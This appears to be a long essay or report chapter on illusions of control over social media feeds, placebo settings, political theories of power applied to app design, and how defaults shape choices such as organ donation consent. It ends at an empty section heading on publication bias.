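ΔP is 60/80 − 15/20 = 0, so she has no control. But she has seen the light come on in 60 rounds when she pressed, and these coincidences are easy to remember. If the light had come on in only 25% of rounds, she would have seen 20 of them, and if she had also pressed only 20 times, she would have seen five. ΔP would still be zero in both cases. Someone who relies on these coincidences will feel most in control when she acts often and the outcome is common. Clark and Wohl report that these are the conditions under which people see connections that aren't there.

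The "door close" button in a lift shows how hard the error can be to correct. Someone in a hurry presses it on every ride, and the doors always close, but she has never seen what happens if she doesn't press it. Similarly, a man who ends every request to a chatbot with "check your answer carefully" and gets mostly good answers may conclude that the phrase keeps the chatbot accurate. He has no answers without the phrase to compare them with. Clark and Wohl mention evidence that instructions to think analytically reduce the illusion in tasks of this kind, perhaps because the instructions prompt people to try doing nothing for a few rounds.

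Another explanation, which the psychologist Suzanne Thompson and her colleagues called the control heuristic, is that people judge their control over an outcome by whether they intended it and whether they can see a connection between it and their action. This usually works. Someone who flicks a switch to turn on a lamp and sees the room light up is right to think she did it. The heuristic fails when the outcome she wanted would have happened anyway. If she has been rejecting betting clips and sees fewer of them once the football season ends, she may wrongly credit her rejections.

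The heuristic also predicts the opposite error, that people may overlook their influence on results they did not intend or that arrive late. A user who falls asleep while her phone plays clips did not intend to affect the next day's feed, so she is unlikely to realize that she helped shape it.

Errors in both directions may have a simpler explanation. Klusowski and colleagues mention that people's estimates of their control may be regressive, meaning that unsure people answer toward the middle of the scale. Someone might guess 30 out of 100 when her true control is 5, which looks like delusion, or 70 when it is 95, which looks like modesty. Experiments that always give people zero control can't detect underestimates, so they make overconfidence seem more general than it is.

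*Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* describes the illusion of control as an inference from the situation and from a person's earlier beliefs. On this view, people who overrate their control may be reasoning normally from a poor sample, rather than being vain or irrational. A designer who decides what they see greatly influences that sample.

### How researchers measure the sense of agency

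The ratings in these tasks are judgements about cause and effect, whereas the sense of agency is a feeling, which is harder to measure. Researchers often use questionnaires, but answers given afterwards may not match what people felt at the time, so some look for signs of the feeling in how people perceive time.

In the usual experiment, a participant watches a fast clock hand, presses a key whenever she likes and hears a tone a quarter of a second later. She then reports where the hand stood at the press and at the tone. People tend to place the two events closer together than they were, for example 200 milliseconds apart instead of 250. The effect is weaker or absent when the participant's finger moves without her intending it. Researchers call this effect "intentional binding", and many treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

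Critics doubt that intention causes binding. The psychologist Marc Buehner found that people also perceive the interval between a button press and its effect as shorter when they watch a machine press the button, so binding may partly reflect the belief that one event caused the other. Binding also does not always correlate with other signs of illusory control. In one experiment, people who were more willing to pay for control also gave higher ratings in a contingency task, but their willingness to pay was not significantly related to binding.

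Binding is also hard to use outside the laboratory, because it needs a single action with a single result. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, could not use it for TikTok, where one clip runs into the next. They relied instead on a questionnaire and people's estimates of how long they had been watching, though they treat the estimates as only a rough guide to the feeling of agency. Twenty people aged 21 to 28 used four versions of TikTok with their own accounts. The first was the normal feed. The second stopped after a fixed number of videos until the user asked for more. The third kept each video paused until the user pressed play, and the fourth combined both changes.

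The average agency score was 4.56 for the normal feed and 5.25 when people had to press play. Stopping the feed at intervals raised it only to 4.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants overestimated how long they had been watching by an average of 271 seconds with the normal feed and 200 seconds with the play button, in sessions that lasted between four and twelve minutes. The time estimates varied widely and there were few participants, so the exact figures should be given little weight.

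The higher scores may not have been a mistake, because the play button gave people real control over when a video started, though no more control over which videos TikTok selected. A company could therefore increase its users' sense of agency without deceiving them and keep all of its power over what they see. Not all participants wanted more agency. Many preferred the version that stopped at intervals, and one said they opened TikTok to be carried along.

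### Settings that do nothing

A more direct way to separate the feeling of control from actual control is to give people a control that doesn't work. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) did this with social media feeds, in an interview study and an online study. One control was a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of the posts in a Twitter feed, but for some people it shuffled the posts at random. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

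When a feed did not do what they expected, people often blamed themselves, even if the control was random. In an older study, Eslami and her colleagues (2015) showed Facebook users which stories the site's ranking had left out of their feeds. Many had thought that their friends were deliberately excluding them. In both studies, people who could not see the ranking program looked for an explanation in what they or their friends had done, because those were the people they knew about, and overlooked the company.

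Later studies found a much smaller placebo effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) tested it on 762 people from a random sample of American adults. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working popularity slider, a placebo slider or no setting. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users copied more of the 2018 design and also found very little effect.

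Hsu and colleagues suggest a reason for the discrepancy. The feed in the 2018 study showed ten posts at a time. People without a slider saw only those ten, while people who moved the slider saw new ones, so even a random slider was of some use. In the new study, people could see more posts by scrolling. If this explanation is right, part of the original effect was not a placebo effect, because the sham slider gave people something they wanted.

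The experiment also tested several reasons why a placebo might please people. If they enjoy clicking, they should have been happier with a button that swapped the first two threads in the feed. If they like variety, a shuffled feed without any setting should have pleased them. Neither made a noticeable difference. If people value having a control available, the slider should have satisfied even those who left it alone, but it did not. The small benefit appeared among people who used a slider, which fits the idea that they expected it to improve the feed and then saw what they expected. According to the statistical model, using the placebo slider raised the chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups, because fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it, and those who did may have differed from the rest in unmeasured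 ways.

In the follow-up, people who had a slider but ignored it felt more in control than people without one, but no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think that people who ignored the slider may have understood the question about control differently from those who used it. Those who ignored it may have meant that they could act if they wished, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed the feed. A survey that asks whether people "feel in control" may therefore mix a feeling of having an option with a belief about its effects.

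Expectations also shape people's experience of AI systems. In studies that Hsu and colleagues review, people who heard that an AI was adapting a game or a puzzle to them felt more immersed or thought they performed better, although no such AI existed. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave people different descriptions of the same mental-health chatbot. These experiments vary what people believe about the machine. To learn whether people overrate the power of their own prompts, a researcher would also have to ask them to predict how the chatbot's answers would differ without a given instruction, and then remove that instruction.

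Audits of real platforms show that users don't always overestimate their control. When Mozilla tested YouTube's controls in 2022, the most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations, and the people Mozilla surveyed already suspected that the buttons did little. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the settings on existing platforms had little effect on people's satisfaction, and that many resorted to tricks such as scrolling quickly past what they disliked. Newer audits have found stronger effects, including the large fall in cooking videos that Kaplan and colleagues measured on TikTok in 2026. A person could have felt equally in charge of her feed on two sites, and been badly wrong about one in 2022 and nearly right about the other in 2026.

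People in the slider experiments saw the feed change at once, an advantage most users lack. A "see less like this" button takes days to work, if it works at all, and a setting meant to delete personal data may never show any result. Users can't compare what happens with and without such a setting, so they have to rely on its label.

### Settings that work but promise too much

A control, such as a privacy setting, can do what its label says and still mislead people about how much it protects them. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein examined what they called the control paradox. According to a summary by Hsu and colleagues, people with finer control over how their information was shared chose to share more of it.

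The paradox depends on the difference between controlling the release of information and controlling what happens to it afterwards. Suppose a social network offers a single switch, "share my profile", and a cautious user leaves it off. The network then replaces the switch with twelve settings, one for each kind of information. She feels able to share her birthday, employer and home town with friends while hiding the rest. The settings all work, but the company can still analyse everything she has released, and a friend can copy it. She has more control over what she releases, but may be more exposed than before.

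This does not show that privacy settings are bad for people. Someone who shares more may have wanted to, and may value what she gets from it. The danger arises when she shares more because she thinks that the settings cover uses that they don't. Hsu and colleagues give several examples of this kind of confusion. Some Facebook users thought that opting out of personalised advertisements would also stop the company from tracking them. Facebook also had a "Friends Only" setting that still let data reach the outside apps that those friends used, and it later paid $5 billion to settle a case. In the first example a working setting had a narrower scope than people imagined, while in the second the label itself misled them. (How far designers can steer people through such features is a separate matter.)

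### Is a false feeling of control worth having?

Some illusions of control seem to help people. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air with extra carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some had a dial that they believed could lower the level. The dial did nothing, but these patients had fewer symptoms of panic and felt less anxious. Other studies have linked a belief in control to better well-being among people who have lost much of their real control through illness, bereavement or old age.

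Designers sometimes defend fake controls on these grounds. Hsu and colleagues mention disabled buttons in lifts and at pedestrian crossings, which may make waiting more bearable for people and have almost no downside for them. They also discuss "benevolent deception", which a person would endorse if she knew of it. Patients seem open to this idea: in a 2013 survey, 76% thought a doctor could acceptably prescribe a placebo if certain it would help, although about 21% thought this was never acceptable.

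The case for a placebo is weaker when a false belief keeps a person from doing something useful. The patient with the dial had to breathe the air anyway, and the passenger in the lift can only wait. But the user of a feed can leave the app, complain to a regulator or warn other people, and she is less likely to do any of these if she thinks a slider is solving the problem. Her contentment then benefits the company whose ranking she dislikes. The illusion also costs gamblers money, since they may keep playing a game whose odds are against them.

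Hsu and colleagues conclude that placebo settings on social media are rarely ethical. People use feeds for many purposes, including news, and someone who thinks she is seeing popular posts when they are random will draw false conclusions about what other people think. Hsu and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a platform that ignores requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder. Even then, the benefit depends on her not finding out, and if she does, she may stop trusting the settings that work.

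Believing too little in one's control also does harm. Someone who assumes that no setting works won't try the ones that do, and will stay with a feed she could have improved. Hsu and colleagues suspect that distrust can produce a "nocebo" effect, in which low expectations spoil people's experience of a working control. Learning how a system operates may help. When Eslami and her colleagues contacted their participants again after two to six months, they found that knowing about Facebook's ranking had made people more active on the site and more confident of their control. Some of that new confidence may have been justified, because people who know that the ranking program exists can at least try to influence it, even though Facebook still controls it.

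### Why real control is hard to provide

König (2022) argues in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* that a company would find it difficult to replace its placebos with controls that work, even if it were willing. To adjust a ranking program, a user has to say what she wants in terms that the program can use. She may know she wants a "healthier" feed, but the program needs a weight for each topic, a level of diversity and a rule for how much popularity should count. Few people have such settings in mind before they start.

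She also can't avoid trade-offs. König's example is an assistant that searches e-mails for requests to meet. Suppose ten of the next hundred e-mails contain such a request. On a cautious setting, the assistant finds six of them and wrongly flags one other message. On an eager setting, it finds nine and wrongly flags twelve. No available setting finds all ten without mistakes, so she has to decide how many false alarms she will accept to avoid missing a request. If she keeps the default, she still accepts one of these trade-offs, perhaps without noticing.

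König cites a project by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which people helped design a program for distributing donated food. They had to say, for example, whether a district's poverty should count twice as much as travel time. Some noticed that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and said that writing down scores helped them reconcile their beliefs. König sees a benefit in this but also a drawback. To control the program, people have to examine themselves as a set of measurable preferences, and in doing so they may give the company another detailed record of who they are.

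König may overstate how much self-examination control requires. People can set a thermostat by trial and error without a theory of comfort. He expects users to find a configuration by playing with the settings, and this could work for anything they can judge quickly, such as the share of baking videos in a feed. It works much less well for goals such as a balanced view of the news, because a person can't tell from her feed what it has left out. She would need a measure of balance, which someone else would have to choose for her.

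Alternatively, a program could work out people's values from their behaviour, so that they never have to state them. König objects that people often do things they would rather not do. The user who wants to give up betting clips may still watch them to the end. A program that learned from her viewing would show her more of them, unless it could also learn that she wishes she wanted something else. She would have to tell it so in a form it could use, or it would have to guess. If it guessed, she would need a way to check and correct the guess.

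## How can a design hold power over the people who use it?

A company that guesses what its users want also decides whether they can correct the guess. It writes the menus, chooses what each button does and can change both overnight. This gives it power over its users. Political scientists have long disagreed about how to detect such power. They mostly studied city councils and legislatures, but their methods also work on an app, and each tends to reveal something the others miss.

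### A forced step

Imagine someone who stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but they would have done it anyway, and nobody would credit the person with power over them. A police officer who makes the traffic turn off at a junction does have power, because most of the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), used this contrast to explain his definition, which counts only what people would not otherwise have done. He then turned it into a subtraction:

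M = P(B does x | A acts) − P(B does x | A does not act)

Dahl calls his measure of power M, for *Macht*, the German word for power. M is the chance that a person does something after someone else tries to influence them, minus the chance that they would have done it anyway. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at 1%, so M is zero. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.98. Psychologists use the same subtraction in their experiments with buttons and lights, but Dahl applies it to a person's behavior instead of a light.

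Suppose the company behind the video app wants its users' phone contacts. When the option to share them is in a settings menu, 8% of users share them. The company then adds a start-up screen with no "skip" button, and 83% share them. (These figures are invented too.) For this one response, M is therefore 0.75. Dahl would call the screen the means of the company's power. The base of that power is whatever the company can exploit, such as the saved clips and followers a user would lose by leaving. The company can measure M by showing the screen to a random half of its users, but the users have no way to run that experiment themselves.

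Dahl also required A's action to come before B's response, which helps identify who has the power. He imagined a corporation whose president seems to be in charge because the top officials carry out every policy he announces. Then someone discovers that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first. Similarly, if a regulator ordered the app company to add an age check, the regulator has power over the company and, through it, over the users.

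The measure does not rank everyone on one scale. Dahl could get ten students to sit a Friday exam they would rather have skipped, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary. The same goes for comparing an app that gets most of its users to hand over their contacts with one that gets a billion people to watch for one more minute.

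### A missing menu item

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) complained that researchers looked for power only where people were making decisions. Powerful people can also keep a question from coming up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making" and described it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues.

The video app's menu might offer a dark background, captions and twelve notification sounds, but no way to block betting clips or see clips in order of date. The company's records would then show that users got every setting they chose. They would show no refused requests for date order, because users had no way to ask for it in the menu.

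Dahl's formula can measure this if the investigator makes the right comparison. Suppose that 30 users in every 100 would switch to date order if they could. All 100 keep the company's ranking when they can't switch, and 70 would keep it if they could, so M is 0.30. But an investigator who starts from the existing menu is unlikely to think of that comparison. Bachrach and Baratz explain where to look beyond that menu.

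*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that earlier work had failed to separate nondecisions caused by covert control from those that result from a general bias. If a menu has no option to sort by date, an executive may have vetoed it, or a team whose bonuses depend on viewing time may never have thought of it. The menu looks the same in both cases, so an investigator would need internal messages or former employees' accounts to tell them apart.

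Bachrach and Baratz used the word "power" more narrowly than Dahl did. For them, A has power over B only if the two want different things and B complies because she fears losing something she values more than what she would gain by refusing. They imagined a sentry who shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" at a man in uniform. If the man is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power, since the man would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too. If the man runs at the gate and the sentry kills him, the sentry has used force, not power, because the man never complied. By this standard, the start-up screen gives the company power over a user who resents sharing her contacts but does so because she can't bear to lose her followers. It gives the company no power over a user who is happy to share them.

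They reserved "influence" for cases without a threat and "manipulation" for cases where A disguises the demand so well that B doesn't notice it. All of these except the obedient soldier's case would count as "power over" on the broader definition used here, but the differences matter to B, because she can weigh a threat and decide to defy it, which she can't do with a demand she hasn't noticed.

Compliance can also mislead an observer. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see them all pass without having any power over Congress. Similarly, a company that tests every change and releases only those that users tolerate will see almost everyone accept its updates. An observer can't tell from this alone whether the company has power over its users or they have power over it.

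### A feed that forms tastes

A company doesn't need to force users to take a step or hide an option from them if they already want what suits the company. Steven Lukes's central argument in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) was that the most effective power may prevent conflict by shaping what people want.

Suppose a man with no interest in gambling joins the video app to watch football. For a year, the app's ranking puts betting clips between the football videos, and by the end he searches for them himself. The app never forced him to. He would ignore an option to block the clips, and he would say he liked his feed if anyone asked.

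It is hard to show that the company contributed to his taste for betting, since he might have picked it up from his friends. The company could find out whether its feed has this effect on average by giving similar users different feeds and comparing what they later search for. But the experiment would not show that betting is against his interests, and Lukes's argument depends on some account of people's interests that goes beyond what they say they want. The same feed may have led someone else to love baking. On the definition used here, the company has power over both people because it can affect what they want, whether or not it has harmed either of them.

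Contentment can have other causes. The political scientist James Scott studied slaves, serfs and prisoners, and argued that people who seem to accept their position are often pretending to in order to survive. Jon Elster, a social theorist, described people who limit their desires to what they think they can get. A user might watch betting clips to keep up with her colleagues, or stop wanting a date-ordered feed once she learns that she can't have one. In either case, her viewing history would look the same as if she really enjoyed what she watched.

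### Robert Moses's low bridges

In these accounts, one person or group has power over another, and a design is at most a means of exercising it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) wanted to give more attention to technical objects themselves. He defined "politics" as arrangements of power and authority among people, and argued that a design can settle these arrangements before anyone uses it.

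Winner's most famous example is the roughly two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s, was responsible for them. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had ordered low bridges to keep twelve-foot-tall buses off the parkways, which would make it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally travelled by public transport, to reach Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park.

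The story spread through the study of technology, often with new details. Two decades later, *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traced it to two of Caro's interviews. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses and recalled the instruction. The other was with a planner, Lee Koppelman, who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the purpose from its height. Joerges found no earlier source. He also noted that a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads already served Long Island. Most importantly, buses and lorries were banned from American parkways almost everywhere, so Moses could hardly have let buses onto his. American engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost a great deal for no benefit.

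Joerges called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and accepted that Moses had blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach, though he noted that not everyone attributes this to prejudice. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to critics, he denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account.

The case against the story casts more doubt on the bridges' effects than on Moses's motives. If a rule already kept buses off the parkways, the low bridges excluded no additional people while the rule was in force. But an official who wanted to keep buses out for good might still have built low bridges, since a later official could repeal the rule more easily than raise two hundred overpasses. The engineer's memory is some evidence that Moses reasoned this way, but it is one man's account, given decades later.

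Winner's general claim doesn't depend on the bridges. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his factory in Chicago, where he was fighting a union of skilled ironworkers. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone. Winner took this account from the historian Robert Ozanne. McCormick saw the machines as a way to get rid of the union's organisers, so the evidence of motive here doesn't rest on the design alone.

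Other designs have had political effects without any such motive. University of California researchers developed a machine that picked tomatoes in a single pass and saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Winner knew of nobody who thought the researchers had plotted this. He also cited steps, buses and plumbing that shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly because their needs had been neglected.

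*The Public Thing* similarly concludes from the dispute that artefacts can have political consequences whether or not anyone intends them. Joerges undermined only the practice of inferring a designer's motives from a finished object. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* adds that people's reasons for creating a technology need not be connected to what it later does.

Winner made a stronger claim about a few technologies, such as the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody could keep safely without a strict chain of command. Few interfaces require a particular arrangement of power in this way. Engineers could build a video app with a ranked feed, a date-ordered feed or both, so the company's choice needs explaining.

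### Scripts and code

Designers have to imagine the people who will use a device. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich argued in 1992 that they build a "script" into it, a set of assumptions about what users know, want and will do. The app's start-up screen is built on the assumption that each user has her own phone and will trade her contacts for videos. A woman who shares a phone with her sister has to give away her sister's contacts too, or do without the app. Joerges mentions a similar case from the sociologist Bruno Latour, an automatic door that disadvantages small children, very old people and anyone carrying parcels.

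In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the lawyer Lawrence Lessig named four ways of regulating people: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he meant the built environment and, online, the code. To keep teenagers away from betting clips, a state could fine anyone who shows them the clips, parents could disapprove, the company could charge for the clips, or its engineers could stop them from playing on teenagers' accounts. A person can break a law and take the consequences, but a teenager whose account won't play the clips usually has no way to disobey.

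Winner compared new technologies to legislation because people have the most freedom to choose at the start and then live with the result for generations. The comparison fits bridges better than apps, because a company can change how its app ranks content at any time. Even then, users' habits and audiences may keep them on the app.

Philosophers have since tried to connect such cases to theories of power. In 2008, Philip Brey examined how technologies help some people gain and keep power over others. Faridun Sattarov, in *Power and Technology* (2019), distinguished four conceptions of power, and each describes something about the video app. The company exercises episodic power when it locks a user out, and has dispositional power because it could do so at any time. Power is systemic insofar as contract law, app stores and advertisers put the company in that position. It is constitutive insofar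 as the feed helps make someone the kind of person who bets. People looking at the same facts can therefore give different answers about whether the app "has power".

### What personalisation adds

Unlike a low bridge, which has the same clearance for everyone, an app can treat each user differently and change that treatment from one minute to the next. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung called this kind of steering a "hypernudge". An ordinary nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, makes one choice more likely without forbidding the others or changing their price much. In a hypernudge, software uses data about many people to choose a nudge for each person, then adjusts the nudge according to what that person does.

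Suppose the ranking program detects that one user closes the app after three dull clips, and that she rarely watches betting clips by day but often finishes them after midnight. It can put a betting clip third at one in the morning, record whether she stays, and try another position the next night. This is a feedback loop, with the user in the place of the room that a thermostat heats. If it reliably kept her watching for as long as the company wanted, the company would have more than power over her, since it would control how long she watches. Yeung's argument shows how a company could come closer to such control, but not how close any company has come. (How much designs change behaviour is a matter for measurement.)

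Personalisation also makes power harder to investigate. Koppelman needed only a yardstick, and anyone could have checked his result. But no two users of a personalised feed see quite the same thing, so investigators may learn little about other people's screens from a complaint about one.

Some personalised steering is manipulation. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Bachrach and Baratz had also emphasised concealment, but they classed manipulation with force because the victim no longer has a choice. In *Online Manipulation*, the victim still chooses, but someone else has covertly interfered with how she chooses.

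A clearly labelled advertisement can still influence people in a hidden way. If a company shows a bookmaker's offer to people who have just lost a bet, because they are then most likely to chase their losses, they see the offer but not the reason for its timing. One test for manipulation is whether the offer would work as well if users were told why they were seeing it. In this case, many people would probably ignore the offer if they knew.

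The definition leaves out some hidden influence. If the company's ranking moves easier recipes to the top for a beginner without telling her, it exploits no weakness and so doesn't count as manipulation, but the company has still used its power over her. The definition may also be too narrow because a friend who openly tries to make someone feel guilty seems manipulative, and a countdown clock on a sale can hurry even shoppers who suspect it is fake. Still, concealment deserves special attention online because a company can know a lot about a user's weaknesses while she doesn't know what it knows.

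### Does the design hold the power, or do its owners?

Dahl confined power to relations among people, including groups, offices and governments. On that view, and on the definition used here, a company can hold power over people through a design, but strictly speaking the design itself can't. Suppose the company went bankrupt and its servers kept running on their last settings, with nobody able to change them. Users would still see betting clips, but the ranking would be an obstacle, like a river without a bridge, and no one would have power over them through it.

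To find out what power a company has over its users, we have to look at what its software can do, and then at who can change it. Winner objected that studying only the owners, and not the design, would make technical things irrelevant. Two companies could have the same owners, motives and legal duties, but if only one had built an app that recognises each user, only that one could time its offers to a user's losses.

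### Effects that nobody intended

Dahl's measure of power doesn't depend on A's intentions, so it can apply where nobody meant to do anything. He even allowed for negative power, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably make his son go swimming instead.

If every effect on other people counted as power, though, nearly everyone would have it. Bachrach and Baratz made this point about a farmer who sells 0.001% of a country's wheat and so affects the price very slightly. The definition used here avoids part of this problem because it is based on abilities. If a software fault fills everyone's feed with betting clips for one night, the company has affected its users by accident. It has power over them because it could do the same on purpose, or prevent it. Intentions still matter when people decide whom to blame, and a company that learns of a harmful effect and leaves it in place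 can no longer call it an accident.

Van de Poel's *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* describes a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is hard. If a million shopkeepers come to rely on the video app for customers, even its owners may no longer be able to change the ranking as freely.

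### Resistance

Users don't always behave as a design intends. Armies and bureaucracies shaped the early computer, as *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* notes, but hippies and nonconformists also took it up. People who dislike what a feed shows them scroll past it quickly, hoping the program will register their lack of interest. Such behaviour is a good reason not to describe a company's power over its users as control. The company can still have power, though, because Dahl's measure of power, M, can be well above zero even when many people refuse.

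Resistance is also harder for some people than for others, and a company can respond to it. Suppose users get past a required step by entering a false phone number. The company can start sending a code to each number, and then only people who can get a spare phone can avoid giving their real number.

### Every design steers

A feed has to start with some clip, and any rule for choosing it will favour somebody. Date order favours accounts that post often. Even a random order would favour a bookmaker that uploads a thousand clips over a baker who uploads one. The company running the feed can't avoid steering its users, so steering alone can't be what is wrong with its ranking.

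A complaint has to point to something more specific than steering. The steering might be hidden or exploit a weakness, the user might be unable to change it, or the company could easily have built something that served her better. (Whether power can be wrong merely because nobody checks it is a separate question.) Captions that are on by default also steer people, but a user who dislikes them notices them at once and can turn them off in seconds. If the ranking shows her betting clips when she is tired, she may never notice the pattern, and the menu has no switch to turn it off.

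## How much do defaults and interface design change what people do?

When someone first opens the video app, the captions are on, the feed follows the company's ranking, and each clip starts as soon as the last one ends. These are defaults, the options that apply when a person makes no choice. Researchers measure a default's effect by giving people different defaults and comparing what they end up with, the same subtraction Dahl used to measure power. The size of the effect depends heavily on which result they measure.

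### Organ donation

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. Under an opt-in rule, people are donors only if they sign up, while under an opt-out rule, also called presumed consent, everyone is a potential donor unless they refuse. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did, although they could have changed it with a single click. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate.

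The opt-out rule produced 40 percentage points more consent than the opt-in rule, but only three points more than a plain question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the influence in this experiment came from the opt-in default, under which some people who would have said yes if asked did not consent.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates for organ donation across European countries. The lowest rate among the opt-out countries, Sweden's 85.9%, was nearly 60 percentage points above the highest rate among the opt-in countries, the Netherlands' 27.5%. But the opt-out figures count everyone who has not refused, so Austria's 99.98% includes anyone who had never thought about donation.

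The difference in actual donors was far smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules. A registered donor may die in a way that rules out donation, the family may object, or the hospital may lack the staff to act in time. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, treats opt-out rules as one factor among many and stresses investment in medical infrastructure.

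Countries with different rules also differ in other ways, so following countries that switch is more informative. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six places that moved to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 countries that kept opt-in. The switch added an average of 1.21 deceased donors per million people a year, about 7%, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.70 to a gain of 3.12. The number of living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%.

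Güntürkün and colleagues propose that living donors became fewer because people under an opt-out rule think the organ shortage is over. In a survey, Austrians, who live under opt-out, were less willing than Germans to give an organ to a friend or a stranger while alive, but just as willing to give one to a close relative. The fall in living donors calls for some caution because three of the six places switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic disrupted transplants, and the comparison only removes this disruption if it was equally severe in the countries that did not switch. An older comparison of countries from 2000 to 2012, *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, also found fewer living kidney transplants under opt-out, but more kidney transplants in total. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* describes the evidence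 on opt-out systems as mixed.

England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out consent for organ donation in 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that English families agreed to donation in 69% of cases in 2020 and 57% in 2025. When the patient had left no decision and the law presumed consent, more than half of families refused. An official evaluation concluded that the law probably did not cause the decline, and public trust in the health service fell over the same period.

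The Dutch government asked every adult to register a choice about organ donation and recorded those who did not answer as having "no objection". Family consent rose from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025, but the share of potential donors with a recorded "no" also rose, from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025, and doctors often no longer approached the families of people who had refused. Among all potential donors, including those who had refused, consent stayed at about 35% throughout. The family consent rate alone would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the new default.

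### How large is the usual effect?

Organ donation is an unusual decision because most people never find out what their choice led to. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in defaults, covering 73,675 people and subjects from pensions to green electricity. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out default raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

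The average effect across all the studies was *d* = 0.68. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. If donations follow a bell curve, for example, a *d* of 0.68 means that the average person under the opt-out default gives more than about 75% of people under the opt-in default.

The effects varied widely around the average. In 46 of the 58 results, the opt-out default clearly increased uptake, while in ten it had no clear effect and in two it reduced uptake. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this may be because people care less about which product they buy than about the environment. A designer who copies a default from one product to another can't assume that it will have the same effect.

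### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they take it as advice from someone who knows better, or because they see it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss. These explanations predict different things. If a user of a video app keeps autoplay on because the switch is four menus deep, moving the switch to the front screen should lead her to turn it off. If she keeps it on because she thinks the company recommends it, moving the switch may have little effect, but she might turn autoplay off if she learns that the company earns more when it is on.

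Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how far each study's default would look like a recommendation, look like the existing state of affairs, or be easier than the alternatives. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated higher on either of the first two, but ease made no detectable difference. Effort may still matter, because few of the studies varied it much. Governments and companies do vary how much effort it takes to opt out. Chile, for example, once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

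Studies that deliberately add effort find an effect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average of *d* = 0.67 for making an option less convenient, though from only five results. Effort can explain little in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, however, because people could switch with a click. Thinking about the decision can also be a kind of effort. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that the default had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide.

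### The dispute over publication bias

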